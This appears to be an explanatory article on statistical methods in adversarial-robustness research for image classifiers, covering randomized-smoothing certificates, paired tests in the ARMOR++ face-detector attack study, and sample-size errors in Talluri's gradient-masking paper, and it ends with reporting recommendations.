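Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and all 100,000 noisy copies get the same class. The defender accepts a failure probability of 0.001. If the true probability of that class were below $0.001^{1/100000}\approx0.99993$, a sample with 100,000 agreeing answers would have a chance of less than 0.001. So 0.99993 is the lower limit, and

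$$R=0.25\times\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)\approx0.25\times3.81\approx0.95$$

Even with perfect agreement, the number of copies limits the radius. A million agreeing copies would raise it only to about 1.09, and 1,000 would give 0.62. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would be 0.57.

The binomial calculation is valid here because the defender generates the noise, so each noisy copy is an independent draw from a known distribution, whatever change the attacker chooses. But when an evaluator runs an attack on test images, no theorem covers the changes that the attack didn't try.

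The certificate has several conditions:

- It applies to the smoothed system, so the defender has to deploy the majority vote with the same noise. The underlying classifier on its own may still be easy to fool.
- It covers Euclidean distance. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean size of about 1.74, so a radius of 0.95 doesn't cover it.
- It guarantees that the answer stays the same, which helps only if the answer is correct.
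- The failure probability applies to each image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual setting of 0.001 as a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Over 10,000 images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. To limit the chance of even one to 0.001, the defender can divide 0.001 by 10,000, which lowers the radius in the example only to about 0.90.
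- The defender has to fix the number of copies in advance. Repeating the procedure with new noise until the radius is large enough would make the stated failure probability wrong.

The simple formula can also miss robustness. It gives no radius when the most common class has a probability of one half or less, even if every other class is much rarer. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that another form of the bound, which also uses the probability of the second most common class, never gives a smaller radius.

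A certificate covers one image and one classifier, so each new classifier needs new certificates. The share of test images with a certificate is still an estimate from a sample. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

### A careful analysis of paired results

*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a new attack on detectors of AI-generated faces with 12 other attacks. Its statistical methods would suit a comparison of defences equally well.

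In the main experiment, they ran every attack on the same 713 images with three seeds. They counted an image as a success if at least two of the three runs fooled the detector, so each image entered the test once and the sample size was 713, not 2,139. They reported the variation between seeds separately, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points for the new attack.

The new attack fooled the detector on 316 images (44.3%), and the best earlier attack did so on 282 (39.6%). The 95% intervals for these rates overlap, since the new attack's starts at 40.7% and the earlier one's ends at 43.2%. An unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.07. But both attacks were run on the same images, and their outcomes differed on only 114. Of these, the new attack alone fooled the detector on 74 and the earlier one alone on 40. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.0019, and the interval for the difference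 in rates runs from 1.9 to 7.7 percentage points. The result remains significant after Holm's correction for 12 comparisons and would also pass Bonferroni's stricter correction, since 12 × 0.0019 is about 0.023.

Korgialas and colleagues ran McNemar's test for only one detector on one set of images. For a second detector and a set of higher-quality images, they describe the new attack's lead as a consistent ordering and don't call it significant. They explain that they tested only comparisons with paired outcomes for each image. But the other comparisons also used majority votes on individual images, so they must have had the data for paired tests there too.

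In one comparison, on 200 images from another collection, the new attack succeeded on 61 and the earlier one on 54. The paper concludes that the difference isn't significant because the confidence intervals overlap. But intervals can overlap when a difference is significant, as they do in the paper's main comparison. A paired test on the 200 images could give a p-value as low as 0.016, if the new attack fooled the detector on all 54 images on which the earlier attack succeeded and on seven others.

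A small error in another figure shows why outcomes for individual images are worth publishing. For the higher-quality images, the paper gives the new attack's success rate as 32.1% of 693. No whole number of images produces that rate, because 222 is 32.0% and 223 is 32.2%. The error is far too small to affect any conclusion, but readers can't trace it without those outcomes, which Korgialas and colleagues plan to release.

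They also calculate a one-sided 95% lower limit for the detector's reliability. It withstood the attack on 55.7% of the images, which gives a limit of 52.5%. They use the same binomial method as randomised smoothing, but without a theorem about other attacks, so the limit applies only to other images of the same kind under this attack. Accuracy could fall well below 52.5% under a stronger attack, or if an image counted as a failure whenever any one of the three runs fooled the detector, which is the appropriate rule when rating a defence.

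### Ten models, five seeds and twelve configurations

Talluri's paper also reports intervals, seeds and a correction for multiple tests, but its sample sizes are harder to interpret. The paper presents software that checks defended models before a full attack. One check looks for gradient masking, where a defence hides the gradient and makes attacks look weak. Another quickly calculates a score from the network's internal features, and this score should rank models in roughly the same order as AutoAttack does.

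To measure how well the rankings agree, Talluri used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The result was 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.93, and the paper gives the sample size as fifty (ten models times five seeds). The seeds changed the test images and the starting points of attacks, but the ten trained models stayed the same, so the fifty measurements show how repeatable the score is on those ten. A claim about other models must count each model as one independent observation, which makes the sample size ten at most. A standard approximation with ten models gives an interval from about 0.56 to 0.93.

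Even ten may be too many, because eight of the models are WideResNets of only two sizes. Readers could learn little from the interval about how well the quick score ranks transformers, and Talluri acknowledges that nobody has shown whether it works for them.

The check for gradient masking detected 11 of 12 configurations known to have the problem. The paper gives an exact 95% interval from 64% to 100%. The standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) gives 61.5% to 99.8%, so the published lower limit is slightly too high.

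A more serious problem is that Talluri set the threshold for this check so that it would detect at least 92% of the same 12 configurations, so neither interval can be used to predict how the check would do on new ones. Predicting that would require fixing the threshold and then testing it on configurations not used to choose it. The test should also include models without gradient masking, because a check that flags every model would detect all 12 configurations.

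The abstract describes the same result as the software being right about 92% of the configurations it flagged, but the experiment measured the share of known problems that the software flagged. The abstract also gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points, while the results section gives it as 11.2 points.

Talluri reports p-values below 0.001 for the full set of checks against each single check, after a Bonferroni correction for 21 tests. Twelve configurations are too few to produce such small p-values for the detection rates. The full set detected 11 of the 12, and the two single checks detected about nine and five. In a paired comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5 for 11 against nine, where the two methods disagree on only two configurations, and 0.03 for 11 against five. Talluri doesn't name the test, but the test must have counted something other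 than configurations, perhaps the seeds.

Treating the seeds as the sample doesn't explain all of the results either. For agreement with AutoAttack, the full set scored 0.82 and the quick score alone 0.78, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04 over five seeds. An ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.11. Pairing the results by seed could give a smaller value, but readers would need the individual results to check. Correcting for 21 tests doesn't fix p-values calculated with the wrong sample size.

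### What a paper should report

A reader can check most of these problems if the paper or its supplementary files contain the following:

- The planned comparison, including the measure, budget, classifiers, method of averaging and any equivalence margin. The authors should label everything they added after seeing results.
- The outcome for every input under every attack and seed, which others need for paired tests and worst-case results.
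- The result for every classifier with and without the defence, including those on which it failed or training didn't converge.
- The size of each difference in percentage points, with an interval and a statement of what the interval covers. Korgialas and colleagues warn that relative changes look large when the starting figure is low. A rise from 2% to 4% robust accuracy is a gain of 100% in relative terms and of two points in absolute terms.
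- The number of training runs and attack runs, their seeds, the variation between them and the way the authors combined them. The authors should also state the independent unit in each test and how many they had.
- The code and the trained models used in the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues cite a re-examination of defences from a 2018 conference in which the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.
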